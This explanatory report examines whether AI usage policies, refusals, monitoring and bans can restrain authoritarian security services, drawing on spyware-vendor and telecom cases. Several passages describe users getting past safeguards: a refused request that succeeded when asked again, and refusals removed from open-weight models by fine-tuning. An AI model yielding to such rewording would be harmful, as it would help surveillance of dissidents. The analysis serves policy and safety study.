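# Can model refusals and usage policies restrain authoritarian state customers?

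## Which states, which controls and what counts as restraint

Usage policies and refusals are the two best-known ways AI developers try to prevent harmful use of their models. A usage policy is a set of written rules that customers must accept to get access. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because it was trained to. Governments, including some that imprison their critics, use the same models as everyone else.

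A security service might want a model's help in watching dissidents in two ways. *Building use* is using the model to design or program a surveillance system, such as software that gathers phone records from every mobile operator in the country. Once the system works, the service no longer needs the model. *Running use* is having the model do the surveillance work itself, such as reading a few thousand social media posts each morning and picking out the writers worth monitoring. This use stops or slows when access ends. The developer can try to limit either use by declining to sell, forbidding the work in its terms, training the model to refuse, monitoring the account or closing it. Sellers of surveillance technology such as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, have faced the same question of how to limit customers' use for years, mostly with products that could not refuse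 requests.

### How a state comes to use a model

A developer's ability to restrain a state service depends heavily on how the service obtained the model. When a ministry or agency signs a contract in its own name, the developer knows its customer and can negotiate, but the customer can use state powers against the developer. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) describes the best-known dispute of this kind, in which the developer Anthropic and the US Department of Defense failed to agree on two uses: mass surveillance of US citizens and lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company was challenging in court when Allison-Hope and Levine wrote in April 2026.

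In other cases the state does not identify itself to the developer. An official may open an ordinary account, and the developer learns who it was afterwards or never. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links one such account to a municipal cyber police unit in China. A contractor or reseller may also do the work on a state's behalf. The same report describes a lone consultant who used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. A state can also download a published model and run it on its own machines, where the developer has no account to close. A project can move from one of these routes to another. The consultant designed the Malian platform with Claude, but the finished product runs on local models.

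Most of the public evidence on AI concerns ordinary accounts and contractors because developers can see what happens on their own services and may choose to publish it. Contracts with security agencies are often confidential, and developers receive no logs from a model copy running on a ministry's server. The record therefore leans towards cases that developers caught. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Its attributions also vary in strength, and whether an account belongs to an official or a contractor is often a guess. For example, Anthropic has only low confidence that a contractor rather than a Chinese state security body ran an operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria.

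### Which states count as authoritarian

People who call a state authoritarian usually rely, knowingly or not, on one of two annual ratings. One is *Freedom in the World* (2026), published by the American non-profit Freedom House. Its analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, for maximum totals of 40 and 60 points. Freedom House weights the two totals equally to rate each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. *Freedom in the World* (2026) rated 59 countries Not Free for 2025, up from 45 for 2005.

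The other rating comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that draws on thousands of country experts. V-Dem sorts countries into four types. In an electoral democracy, according to Our World in Data's summary, citizens can take part in meaningful, free and fair multi-party elections. A liberal democracy adds individual and minority rights, equality before the law, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive. Electoral autocracies hold elections that fall short of the democratic standard, and closed autocracies do not hold even flawed elections for the most important offices. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025. Twenty-one countries are close enough to the line between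 democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on either side, so the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

A vendor that refused to sell to authoritarian governments would therefore bar 59 countries by one rating and 92 by the other. Nord and colleagues, for example, list Serbia as an electoral autocracy, while Freedom House discusses it among the "weaker democracies". Whatever the label, Serbian police and intelligence services have reportedly used several spyware products against journalists, civil society figures and protest organisers, and have secretly installed one of them, NoviSpy, on people's devices during arrests and police interviews.

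There are deeper reasons to distrust a country rating as a guide to one agency. Freedom House measures the freedom of people in a territory, which armed groups and foreign powers also affect, rather than grading the government. According to its *FAQ*, harm that a government does abroad counts in the score of the country where the victim lives, not in its own. This is a serious gap for AI sellers, because a security service can use a model to track exiles in Vancouver as easily as critics at home. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on AI companies to act against such cross-border repression. The rating categories are also wide. Azerbaijan has been Not Free since 2002, though its score has fallen from 33 to 6 out of 100 over the past two decades. Ratings can also change during a contract. The United States lost its place among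 V-Dem's liberal democracies in the 2025 data, after more than fifty years.

Elected governments misuse these tools too. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, found that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies, bought commercial spyware or digital forensics technology between 2011 and 2023. Police can use forensics technology properly, so these purchases do not give a rate of abuse for either group. An earlier inventory from the Carnegie Endowment (2021) includes Spain, then rated a liberal democracy, because its government had targeted Catalan politicians. Allison-Hope and Levine write that US federal agents used AI and other digital tools to track protesters and undocumented migrants during an immigration crackdown in Minnesota.

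The ratings are still useful to a vendor because they are fair evidence of whether a country's courts and newspapers are independent. Where they are, victims can seek redress and agencies have some reason to fear discovery. Otherwise, the vendor's own controls may be the only check left. But a rating is poor evidence of what a particular police laboratory will do with a product.

### What a company owes under the UN Guiding Principles

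The usual standard for judging a vendor's conduct is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles cover companies of every size, but they are not law and, by their own terms, create no new obligations under international law. Their core is human-rights due diligence, the process by which a company identifies, prevents, tracks and answers for harm to people's rights connected with its business.

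A company should begin by identifying the harm it might be involved in, both before it enters a new relationship and at intervals afterward, since conditions change. It should consult the people at risk. When it cannot, as is likely when the buyer is the police force of a repressive state and those at risk are dissidents, it should consult independent experts and human rights defenders instead.

What a company should do next depends on how it is connected to the harm. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution and use its *leverage*, its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct, to reduce what remains. The hardest case is when a company has not contributed, but its product links it directly to what a customer does. It then has to weigh how much leverage it has, how much it depends on the relationship, how severe the abuse is, and whether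 leaving would itself hurt people. If it lacks leverage, it should try to get more, perhaps by acting jointly with others. If it cannot, it should consider ending the relationship. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show ongoing efforts to reduce the harm, and it should accept the legal, financial or reputational consequences of staying.

The company should also track whether its response works and be ready to report on it publicly. Finally, it should provide remedy to victims, or help provide it, if it caused or contributed to the harm, but if it is only directly linked to the harm, it may take part in the remedy without being required to.

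Much therefore depends on whether an AI developer *contributes* to repression or is merely *linked* to it, and the Principles, written long before current models, do not settle this. If a model drafts a dossier on an activist, one can argue that the developer contributed, since its machines produced the document that the police will use. But the developer may have forbidden such work and the user may have hidden its purpose, which looks more like a link. That second argument weakens the longer the developer could have noticed and did nothing.

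A developer's leverage also depends on how the state gets access to the model. The developer may have a lot of leverage over an agency with a signed contract. It can do little more than cut off service to an officer using an alias, and it has almost no leverage over a state running its own copy.

Other laws can bind companies where the Principles do not. Many countries allow criminal or civil claims against companies for complicity. In international criminal law, the prevailing test is whether the accused knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime. Good due diligence helps a company's defence but does not guarantee that it will succeed. The knowledge requirement is awkward for AI developers, because a company that monitors its users is more likely to know about their crimes.

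Allison-Hope and Levine argue that a company should apply human rights standards even when its customer is a government that makes the law. The case for deferring to the government is respectable, because elected governments, unlike founders and shareholders, answer to the public. But Allison-Hope and Levine reply that national law can permit abuses, that governments break their own laws, and that a company which accepts "all lawful use" in Washington will find it harder to resist the same demand elsewhere. The last point bears most directly on authoritarian customers, who can write the law under which they watch their opponents.

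### The controls

A usage policy governs what the user does. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and found that they become legally binding through terms of service or a model's licence, with penalties such as a cap on queries or a ban. The policies contained 127 distinct prohibitions, but only seven of the 30 explicitly named surveillance as of April 2024, and developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. Anthropic's current policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling.

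Refusals govern what the model does, and developers produce them mainly by training. People or other models grade sample answers, and further training makes the preferred ones, including refusals of harmful requests, more likely. This training does not guarantee a refusal, so a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another. Many developers also add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers.

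An access control is any measure, such as an identity check or a regional block, that limits who can use a model, from which country and on whose machines. Monitoring begins once a user has access. Anthropic says its staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, then ban the accounts, improve the safeguards and share what they learned.

Monitoring and bans require a *hosted* model, one that runs on machines controlled by the developer or a cloud partner. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample released their flagship models this way. The licence may still include a usage policy, but the developer does not see what users do. Users can also weaken or remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning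 it, which means training it further on new data.

| How the state uses the model | What the developer knows | Controls that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared contract | The agency's name and its stated purpose | Negotiated rules, refusals, access control; monitoring if the model is hosted and the contract allows it |
| Ordinary account | What the user typed; the user's identity only after investigation | Standard usage policy, refusals, regional blocks, monitoring, bans |
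| Contractor or reseller | The contractor's activity, seldom the agency behind it | Refusals, monitoring and bans, which leave the agency with whatever it has already received |
| The state's own copy | Usually nothing | Licence terms, and any refusals that survive fine-tuning |

### Four degrees of restraint

A control can fail to stop an agency and still make a difference to it, so it helps to separate four effects.

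*Preventing* an act means that the agency never carries it out, with this model or by any other means. Proof of that is scarce. A logged refusal shows only that somebody asked and that one attempt failed, not what the person did next, and outsiders seldom learn whether the agency had a substitute.

*Delaying* an act can mean holding it up for a minute or a year. Anthropic reports that in one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user got workable guidance by asking again. Replacing a whole product takes far longer than repeating a request. Delay matters most when repression is planned for a particular date, since a briefing on a march's route is of little use once the march is over.

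Sometimes the agency still gets what it wants, but has to spend more on salaries or hardware, or accept poorer work from a weaker model. This is *raising the cost*. The increase can be large. Anthropic says that a Chinese unit collecting intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office with an AI assistant. Without any such assistant, the unit would have to rehire analysts, which a rich state may be willing to pay for, or watch fewer people, as a poor state may have to.

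*Exposing* an act means that people outside the agency, perhaps including the targets, find out about it. Somebody must hold records and be willing to publish them, so exposure is more likely with hosted models. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported Anthropic's findings about Mali, China and Iran the day Anthropic released them in September 2026. The ban on the consultant's account did not affect the Malian platform, which was already running on local machines, but Malians can now read which agency it serves and what it collects about them.

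## Screening government buyers before a sale

A vendor has its best chance of restraining a government before the sale, when it can still refuse. NSO Group has given more detail than most of its competitors about how it decides whether to sell, and leaks, lawsuits and forensic work have since revealed what some of its customers did. Its Pegasus spyware infects a phone and lets the operator read encrypted messages, track the owner's location and switch on the microphone and camera. *Litigating Commercial Spyware* (Berger, 2026) explains that later versions work without the target clicking on anything.

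### NSO's procedure

NSO Group's *Human Rights Policy* (2019) committed the company to licensing its products only to "vetted and legitimate government agencies" investigating serious crime and terrorism. The company added a formal due-diligence procedure in April 2020. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) set out the procedure, and its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) updated it.

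NSO's compliance staff first score the buyer's country out of 100, using published indices of human rights, press freedom, rule of law and corruption, including Freedom House's. In 2021 NSO raised the lowest acceptable score from 20 to 25. It also keeps a list of countries with which it will not do business, which had 58 entries by the end of 2023.

The staff then grade the proposed sale from A to D according to the product, the type of agency and its mission, where the agency may use the product and for how long. A grade of D rules out the sale regardless of the country. Otherwise, the grade and the country score together determine the risk level. If a country scores 50, for example, a grade A sale is low risk, B is moderate and C is elevated.

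The higher the risk, the more NSO has to find out about the buyer. Its sources include press searches, questionnaires for its own sales managers, interviews with the buyer, reports from investigation firms and opinions from local lawyers. A management committee then decides on every customer, and a committee of the board can veto the riskier ones. Israel's Defense Export Controls Agency must also license each sale of Pegasus, and NSO says the agency has refused several applications.

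The buyer signs a contract promising to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, to have an independent authority approve surveillance in writing, and not to target people for their opinions or for defending human rights. The buyer must also tell NSO about any misuse and cooperate if NSO investigates. The contract defines the permitted purposes, but the definitions leave room for abuse. By 2023 its definition of a "national security threat" excluded mere embarrassment to the government but included "incitement to violent overthrow of the government", a charge that authoritarian states often bring against peaceful opponents.

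NSO also trains its customers in human rights. In 2020 it held 18 sessions, which about 127 of their staff attended. From 2021 through 2023 only about 14 customers took part, although NSO had 56 at the end of 2023.

After the sale, an investigation usually begins with a complaint. NSO's staff check whether the accused agency is a customer and whether the alleged attack was technically possible. If the complaint seems credible, a team led by a lawyer questions the agency and asks for the system's logs, which NSO says the customer cannot alter. A customer that refuses to cooperate can lose access. But NSO does not tell victims what it found, or even confirm that the agency is a customer, because its contracts require confidentiality.

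### What the company has disclosed

| | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries |
| New business rejected over human rights | About 15% of Pegasus opportunities from May 2020 to April 2021; over $300 million in total to date | About 10% of opportunities since 2021; over $80 million a year on three-year terms |
| Complaints and investigations | 12 complaints in 2020, of which 5 led to full investigations | 39 complaints and 19 investigations since January 2021 |
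| Customers cut off | 5 disconnected since 2016 after misuse investigations; 5 other engagements ended over human rights concerns | 6 suspended or terminated |
| Revenue lost | Over $100 million | $57 million |

For 2024, according to TechCrunch, NSO reported three investigations, one customer dropped and more than $20 million in rejected business.

If these figures are right, NSO's committee does reject some deals, and the screening has cost the company substantial revenue. Between 2021 and 2023, NSO rejected about a tenth of its new opportunities, but these made up roughly 35% of the value of the deals that its sales staff put forward. If both percentages cover the same deals, the average rejected deal was almost five times as large as the average of the rest.

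But NSO names no customers, so outsiders cannot check the figures or add them up. The Jerusalem Post's *Has NSO phone hacking co finally gone transparent* notes that NSO had reported three cancelled contracts by December 2019. *NSO Group burned up most of its cash* (2021), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, cites a source who said the company had shut off at least seven customers since 2019. All these counts could be correct, since they cover different periods and may define a lost customer differently.

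Some of NSO's interpretations of its figures are doubtful. In 2021 it said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of customers' uses of Pegasus. This doesn't measure the rate of abuse, because people seldom find out that their phones are infected and so cannot complain. In 2023 NSO credited its compliance work with a "significant reduction" in complaints, but 39 complaints in three years is an average of 13 a year, compared with 12 in 2020. Complaints may have peaked in 2021, but NSO did not publish the yearly totals that would show this.

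NSO's January 2026 report no longer discloses how many customers it has, how many buyers it turned away or how many customers it dropped for abuse, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. NSO presents itself there as a regulated defence supplier with an established compliance programme. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, replied that the company still has no problem selling to autocrats. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now said that NSO had offered no evidence of its enforcement.

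NSO argues more broadly that critics count only the harm. It says its customers have used Pegasus to stop terrorist attacks, free hostages and break up drug and paedophile rings, but that secrecy prevents it from publishing the details. In *NSO Group responded to investor guide on high-risk technologies*, published by the Business & Human Rights Centre, the company asked investors to weigh the public interest in saving lives alongside the risk of misuse. That request is reasonable, and some of the successes are probably real. But they do not show whether the screening works, because a police force can use the same licence to catch a kidnapper and to follow a reporter.

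### What customers did with Pegasus

The largest body of evidence comes from the Pegasus Project, a 2021 investigation by more than 80 journalists. According to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*, they worked from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the customer infected the phone; proving that requires a forensic examination. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its technology.

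That denial is now hard to believe. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) draws on internal NSO documents that emerged in WhatsApp's lawsuit against the company. NSO staff carried out test attacks on certain phones while demonstrating Pegasus in May 2019, and those phones' numbers appear in the leaked list on matching dates.

In Saudi Arabia's case, Amnesty's technicians found that the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, was hacked a few days after his murder in Istanbul in 2018. NSO says its technology was not used against Khashoggi or the relatives reporters had asked about. Berger also cites a January 2026 news report that Saudi Arabia had been ordered to pay £3 million to a dissident in London over Pegasus spying.

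Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* (2021) lists the activists Maati Monjib and Abdessadak El Bouchattaoui and the journalist Omar Radi among Morocco's targets. A former Moroccan domestic intelligence officer has since described four years of Pegasus operations that began in 2017. Morocco has long denied using Pegasus against its critics. Business & Human Rights Centre's *An investigation links NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to the surveillance of journalists* adds that the leaked list included a Spanish number belonging to Aminatou Haidar, a human rights activist from Western Sahara.

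Much of this happened before NSO adopted its procedure in April 2020, as the company can fairly point out, but the attacks in Serbia came later. In February 2025 Amnesty reported Pegasus attacks on two Serbian journalists, the third time in two years it had documented such attacks on Serbian civil society. CyberScoop has since reported that the Citizen Lab confirmed another Pegasus infection in Serbia in 2026. NSO does not name its customers, but Krapiva lists Serbia among the countries to which Israel has approved sales. Even if the sale predated the procedure, NSO's rules require it to repeat due diligence on each customer every year.

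### Hacking Team's policy and its emails

Outsiders know little about how NSO's committees debate a sale. They know much more about Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold a similar product called Remote Control System, because in July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including years of internal email.

In its published customer policy, Hacking Team promised to sell only to governments and to avoid countries blacklisted by the United Nations, European Union or United States. It also promised to have an outside panel review potential sales and to stop supporting customers it believed had used its product in gross human rights abuses.

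Hacking Team's leaked files included a 2012 invoice for €480,000 to Sudan's National Intelligence and Security Service. At the time, the United States had broad sanctions on Sudan and the UN had an arms embargo on Darfur. When a UN panel asked about Sudan, Hacking Team replied in early 2015 that it had no current business there and did not mention the earlier sale. An internal customer list marked Sudan as "not officially supported".

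Ethiopia is the better test of the policy because Hacking Team had a public warning. In February 2014 the Citizen Lab reported that someone had used the company's spyware against journalists at Ethiopian Satellite Television, a broadcaster run by Ethiopians abroad. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the leaked emails, found that the company kept training Ethiopian agents and negotiating further business. After a second Citizen Lab report in March 2015, Hacking Team suspended the customer for a time and asked for an explanation. The Ethiopian agency answered that its target belonged to an opposition group that the government classed as terrorist. In the emails, staff worried less about the journalists than about clumsy hacking that had exposed their product.

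The Ethiopian agency was an acceptable customer on paper because it was a real government body pursuing what Ethiopian law called terrorism. A contract that limits spyware to terrorism investigations does little to protect the opposition in a country where the government decides who is a terrorist.

In 2012 the Citizen Lab found FinFisher, spyware sold by the Anglo-German company Gamma, in emails sent to Bahraini activists. Gamma denied selling to Bahrain and suggested that someone had stolen a demonstration copy. Files that a hacker leaked in 2014 appeared to show Gamma giving technical support to a customer in Bahrain whose targets included lawyers and opposition politicians.

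### Why abusive buyers get through

At NSO, people with an interest in a sale supply much of the information about the buyer and also decide whether to approve the deal. Sales managers answer questionnaires about the buyer. By 2023, the management committee that rules on every customer consisted of the chief executive, the head of the client business division and the general counsel. In 2021, the board committee above it consisted of three NSO executives and two people from Novalpina, the investment firm behind the company. The board committee's one independent director in 2023 was Yuval Karniel, whom NSO Group had listed as an outside adviser in 2021. This doesn't mean that the committee members acted in bad faith, and they did reject large deals. But when they approve a doubtful one, the export authority is the only body without a stake in the company that can stop it.

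An export authority that wants a foreign government's diplomatic support has a reason to overlook that government's record. Berger cites reports that Israel used Pegasus in its diplomacy with the United Arab Emirates, and that Mexico and Panama began voting more favourably to Israel at the UN after getting access to it. The Israeli defence ministry announced tighter controls after the Pegasus Project, but these don't remove the incentive.

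Country scores flag the obvious cases, but a vendor can sell anyway. Azerbaijan had a poor rating long before Pegasus first infected the phone of the journalist Khadija Ismayilova. The infections continued for almost three years, according to Scoop's *Pegasus Rides Again*. A country score can also miss an abusive agency. Around 2017, Berger notes, somebody used NSO's spyware against supporters of a tax on sugary drinks in Mexico, which holds competitive elections and belongs to the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. NSO's procedure also considers the agency, but the country score helps set the depth of the review, so an abusive police unit in a well-rated country may get only a light one.

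A reseller can stand between the vendor and the buyer. In July 2026, *Codename Morgan* (Bautista, Layan and colleagues, 2026) reported that an Emirati intermediary had helped Morocco get Pegasus. The North Africa Post's *Accusation without proof, Forbidden Stories mired in anti-Moroccan agenda* (2026) objects that the story rests on one pseudonymous source, with no contract, invoice or export licence. The first part of that objection is too strong, because the African Mirror reports that a second former intelligence source confirmed the arrangement, and that reporters found in the leaked list the phone numbers of officers the first source had named. According to Amnesty International, operators often tested Pegasus on their own phones, so one would expect the officers' numbers to be there. The lack of paperwork is a fair criticism, though a purchase through an intermediary could leave no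 direct contract. The intermediary's exact role is still unclear.

Once the sale is complete, the vendor relies mainly on the buyer's promise. NSO is more involved in its customers' operations than it suggests when it says that it cannot see in real time whom they target. Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO Group’s alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*, reported from court documents that NSO, rather than its customers, installs the spyware. Amnesty International found that the company runs the servers that deliver attacks and carry back the stolen data, and that its staff watch customers' systems around the clock for security alerts. According to NSO's manual, those staff cannot view information about targets, which may well be true. Even so, NSO built this monitoring to detect events that might expose Pegasus, and it learns of abuse mostly from outsiders. In 2020, 11 of its 12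 reviews followed reports from outside whistleblowers, the press or campaign groups.

This also makes NSO's denials difficult to assess. In OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says*, the security researcher Etienne Maynier notes that NSO says it has no access to customers' target lists, yet has firmly guaranteed that customers did not target certain people. NSO may have asked the customers or inspected their logs, but outsiders cannot verify the answer.

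An independent audit could settle such questions. NSO says it may require riskier customers to undergo on-site audits by its own staff or a third party, but its reports include no audit findings. In December 2025, the Business & Human Rights Centre invited NSO to answer due-diligence questions written for investors. NSO replied but addressed none of them.

### The State Department's checklist

In September 2020 the US State Department published guidance for companies selling products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. It applies the UN Guiding Principles to these sales and addresses several gaps in NSO's procedure. Under the guidance, an exporter should first consider how a government could misuse the product. It should then examine the records of both the particular agency and the country, check whether local law permits surveillance that violates human rights, and look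 into everyone else involved in the deal, including distributors and resellers.

If the risk is high, the guidance advises the exporter to adapt the product, for example by removing or limiting features, and to write safeguards into the contract. After the sale, the exporter should keep checking, give victims and whistleblowers a way to complain, and report publicly on its practices. The guidance lists warning signs for many of these steps, such as an agency's history of using similar products against journalists. The exporter should treat these as reasons to investigate further or decline the sale.

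The checklist would have prompted Hacking Team to consider how the Ethiopian agency treated journalists, and NSO to consider any middleman in Rabat. But it is voluntary, and each company assesses its own answers. In 2021 NSO Group said it would compare its processes with the guidance, but its 2023 report gave no result of that comparison. The State Department does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the guidance, but in 2025 it sharply cut back the bureau responsible for it. An exporter that follows the guidance today may therefore have nobody in Washington to consult about a doubtful buyer.

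## Limiting misuse of equipment already installed in a country's networks

Unlike a spyware company, which can turn a buyer away, a telecom company has usually committed itself to a country long before the abuse begins. A phone network operator needs a state licence, and the law normally obliges it to provide a means of interception. Its masts, data centres and employees are within reach of the police and the army. In September 2012 the Uzbek government seized all the assets of the mobile operator MTS. Connectivity Business quoted a spokeswoman for a rival, TeliaSonera, who called this one of the worst things that can happen to a telecom company.

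Companies that only make network equipment have fewer people at risk, but they still have to build what their customers' licences demand.

### Interception on request and direct access

In most democracies, police who want to intercept calls send the operator an order naming a phone number. The operator's staff check that the order is lawful, then switch on interception for that number or copy out stored records, such as whom the customer called and from where. They can refuse or challenge a defective order, and they can publish the number of orders they receive.

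Under *direct access*, the state has its own connection to the network and its officers choose the targets. The law may still require them to get a warrant, but the operator never sees it and has no order to check, refuse or count. The operator may never learn whose calls the state is recording.

### Nokia Siemens Networks in Iran

In the second half of 2008, Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German joint venture, sold Iran Telecom a product called the Monitoring Centre, which can intercept local phone calls. Index on Censorship's *Nokia Siemens aiding Iran phone monitoring* (2009) reports that the company confirmed the sale in June 2009, while Iranians were protesting over a disputed presidential election.

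In its defence, the company told BBC News (2010) that it had supplied "very basic surveillance" of the kind used throughout the European Union and the United States, that operators need such a capability to get a licence, and that the technology could not monitor or censor the internet. All of this may be true, but Iran's police, unlike European police using the same equipment, did not have to answer to independent courts and newspapers.

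The European Parliament's *Resolution on Iran*, adopted in February 2010, accused the company of being instrumental in the persecution and arrest of dissidents. It also called for a ban on exporting surveillance technology to governments that could use it against free expression.

In 2009 Nokia Siemens Networks halted all work on monitoring centres in Iran and sold its entire monitoring-centre business. In its *Statement to the European Parliament Public Hearing on New Information Technologies* in June 2010, the company admitted that it should have understood the situation in Iran better beforehand. That September it told Shirin Ebadi, the Iranian lawyer and Nobel peace laureate, that it knew of credible reports that the authorities were using communications technology to suppress political activity.

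This was a fuller admission than NSO or Hacking Team made, but it came after the sale. Halting work prevents new installations and ends support, but it does not switch off a centre that is already running. Selling the business also left its new owner to decide which governments could buy future centres.

### Telia in Uzbekistan and its neighbours

TeliaSonera, later renamed Telia Company, was a Nordic telecom operator whose major shareholders included the Swedish and Finnish governments. It owned or part-owned networks across the former Soviet Union, and in 2007 it became the majority owner of the Uzbek operator later called Ucell.

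In 2012 the Swedish television programme *Uppdrag granskning* broadcast "Black Boxes", the result of a four-month investigation into the telecoms company TeliaSonera. According to Index on Censorship, the company gave security services in undemocratic countries full and uncontrolled access to its networks and databases. The reporters interviewed opposition politicians, activists and journalists from Belarus, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan, Georgia and Kazakhstan. Shareholders, including the Swedish and Finnish governments, criticised the company heavily.

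TeliaSonera responded by adopting a policy on free expression and privacy, drafting common principles with other operators, and publishing figures on the government requests it received. The figures could not include direct access by the security services, because only the services knew how often they had used it.

The company announced in September 2015 that it would leave the region. RFE/RL's *TeliSonera to exit troubled markets in ex-Soviet Union* (2015) lists commercial and legal reasons for the exit, namely bribery investigations, trouble getting cash out and difficulty finding out who its local partners really were. In 2017 US authorities brought cases over more than $330 million in bribes in Uzbekistan, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse. The company had become a party to corruption as well as surveillance because it wanted to keep its licence.

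*Telia sells bribes-tainted Uzbek telecoms holding* (bne IntelliNews, 2018) reported that Telia sold its direct holding in Ucell to the Uzbek government for $215 million in December 2018. Ucell then had 7.1 million subscribers. The state whose security services had been tapping the network now owned it. This may have changed little for people under surveillance, since Telia had not been able to stop the tapping.

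### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a telecoms operator majority-owned by the Norwegian state, entered Myanmar in 2014, when the country seemed to be moving away from military rule. It came to serve about 18 million people there. The fullest account of its last year in the country is *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025), by the Norwegian National Contact Point, which hears complaints under the OECD's non-binding guidelines for multinational companies. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, filed the complaint on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar.

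In Myanmar, Telenor considered each government request for stored records of a customer's identity, calls and location under a manual that referred risky cases as high as the chief executive. It refused outright to activate real-time interception, at first because Myanmar lacked legal safeguards and, from 2018, also because of European and Norwegian sanctions. But it bought, installed and tested the interception equipment, and left it ready for use.

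Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. According to Telenor (2025), soldiers forced their way into the company's data centres at about two o'clock that morning and ripped out cables at the Mandalay site. Two weeks later, Telenor stopped publishing the orders it received after learning that disclosure could endanger its employees. It kept refusing to activate interception, and the regime barred key foreign staff from leaving the country.

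Telenor complied with 86% of requests for historical data in 2019, 94% in 2020, and all of them after the coup. It received 153 such requests in 2021, more than twice as many as in 2019, and a single request could cover many phones. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026), in *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*, reported for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that internal documents show the company knew it was putting customers' lives in danger.

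The customers now suing Telenor know of at least 1,253 phone numbers whose data it shared, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative. Telenor handed over the records of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament, a few weeks before the regime imprisoned him. The regime later hanged him. According to Claims Journal's *Telenor Sued Over Claims It Exposed Myanmar Customers to Junta Repression* (2026), another activist, Aung Thu, says that Telenor's data formed the basis for his re-arrest and came up at his trial. The contact point did not examine individual cases. It thought the records were probably one of several sources for the authorities, who could also get data from banks, apps and other operators.

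Telenor considered surrendering its licence, abandoning the network or selling the business. It expected the army to reject a surrender and to punish local staff if the company abandoned the network. That left a sale, which the army wanted. In July 2021 Telenor announced that it would sell the business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. By November it was publicly known that the regime would insist on a local majority owner. That owner turned out to be Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with close ties to the junta. Telenor ran an integrity check on Shwe Byain Phyu but never spoke to it. As far as the contact point could establish, the contract with M1 contained no human rights conditions.

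The sale closed on 25 March 2022 and included the customers' stored records and the interception equipment. Telenor says it could not delete the records safely. They were on tapes as well as in digital form, so soldiers would probably have noticed before the work was finished, and employees could have faced execution under martial law.

The contact point accepted that the danger to staff was grave, but found that Telenor should not have put employees first in every case without weighing the danger to particular customers, and that it had not helped at-risk customers protect themselves. It did not settle where Telenor's role fell between contributing to the abuses and being linked to them, but it wrote that giving user data to a junta that spies on its opponents may count as contribution. Telenor objected that the contact point had overlooked critical facts by leaving out information kept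 confidential for safety reasons.

Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters in September 2026. They suspect the company of aiding crimes against humanity in Myanmar and of transferring sanctioned surveillance equipment without the foreign ministry's permission, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar* (2026). The same week, a court allowed the customers' class action to proceed, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor has appealed. It maintains that its employees risked prison, torture or death and that it had no real choice.

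### What the industry's standards require

Nokia Siemens Networks, TeliaSonera and Telenor belonged to the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue, a group of operators and equipment makers that published common principles in 2013. Members agreed to assess human rights risks, set up a procedure for handling government demands, look for ways to limit the harm from unlawful ones, and report on their progress every year. They were also supposed to protect employees whom a refusal might put at risk, but the principles did not cover what to do when protecting employees endangers customers.

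In 2017 most of the members, including these three companies or their successors, moved to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics had founded in 2008. GNI asks its members to insist that governments put demands in writing and state their legal basis, to interpret those demands narrowly, to challenge any that appear unlawful, and to tell users as much as the law allows.

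GNI also requires periodic independent assessments, which the Dialogue did not. An assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and examines a sample of real cases. GNI's board, which includes both companies and outside groups, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and is improving over time.

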